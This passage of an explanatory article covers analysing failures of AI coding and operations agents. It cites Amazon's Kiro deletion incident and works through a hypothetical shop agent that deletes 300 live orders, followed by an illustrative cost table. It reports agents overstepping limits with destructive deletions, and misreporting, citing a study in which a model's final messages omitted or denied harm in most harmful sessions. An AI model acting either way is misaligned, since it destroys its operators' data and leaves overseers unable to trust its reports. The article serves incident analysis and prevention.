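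As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could also have made the deletion by hand. But that may not have been likely, because an engineer might have preferred a smaller repair. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its statement contains no counts. Amazon also did not say whether the engineer approved the deletion, although Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If the engineer did approve it, asking the same person for another approval would be a poor fix.

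### Finding the cause and comparing fixes

A firm can use the same procedure for its own failures. Suppose that while working on staging, the web shop's agent deletes 300 old orders to make its test easier to read. Staging uses the production database, so the orders disappear from the live shop, and the repair costs €3,000.

The staff first use the audit log and the record of tool calls to establish what happened. The agent's explanation isn't enough. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

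The staff then list the conditions that contributed to the loss: the agent chose to delete orders, no rule prohibited it, staging shared a database with production, and nobody had practised restoring a backup. They imagine removing one condition at a time and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. Removing the agent altogether would always prevent the harm, so that test is uninformative. The staff should instead imagine replacing the agent with an employee who has the same job and password.

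Sometimes it is obvious whether a change would have prevented the failure, as with separate databases. When that depends on the model's choice, the staff can replay the job several times on an isolated copy of the system. A few runs without harm prove little, however. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* estimates that 15 such runs are still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 20%, and 30 runs with a rate of up to about 11%.

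Removing one condition at a time can also mislead staff when the harm could have happened in two ways. Suppose the agent could open the production database with either its own password or one stored in the staging software. Withdrawing either password leaves the other working, so the staff might conclude that neither mattered. If no single change prevents the harm, they should try removing conditions in pairs.

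The last step is to compare costs. The figures below are invented and assume that the failure would happen once a year if nothing changed. Practising the restore doesn't prevent the deletion but cuts the cost of the repair to €300.

| Change | Replays in which live orders disappear | Yearly cost of the change | Expected yearly loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | €0 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
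| A newer model | 4 of 10 | €1,200 | €1,500 | €2,700 |
| A written rule against deleting orders | 6 of 10 | €0 | €2,250 | €2,250 |
| A separate staging database | 0 of 10 | €800 | €0 | €800 |
| Frequent backups and a practised restore | 8 of 10 | €500 | €300 | €800 |

The shop probably doesn't know how often such failures happen, but it can work out how often they would have to happen for each change to pay for itself. The newer model saves €1,500 per failure and costs €1,200 a year, so it breaks even if the failure would otherwise happen once every 15 months. The separate database breaks even at one failure every 3.75 years, and the practised restore at one every 5.4 years.

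When deciding whether a change is worth its cost, the staff should count every failure it would prevent, including those that haven't happened yet. Once the shop can restore its orders from a backup for €300, a separate database saves only another €300 a year on lost orders, which is less than it costs. But the shared database can also cause the shop to undercharge customers or send test orders to the warehouse, and restoring a backup wouldn't recover the money or the parcels.
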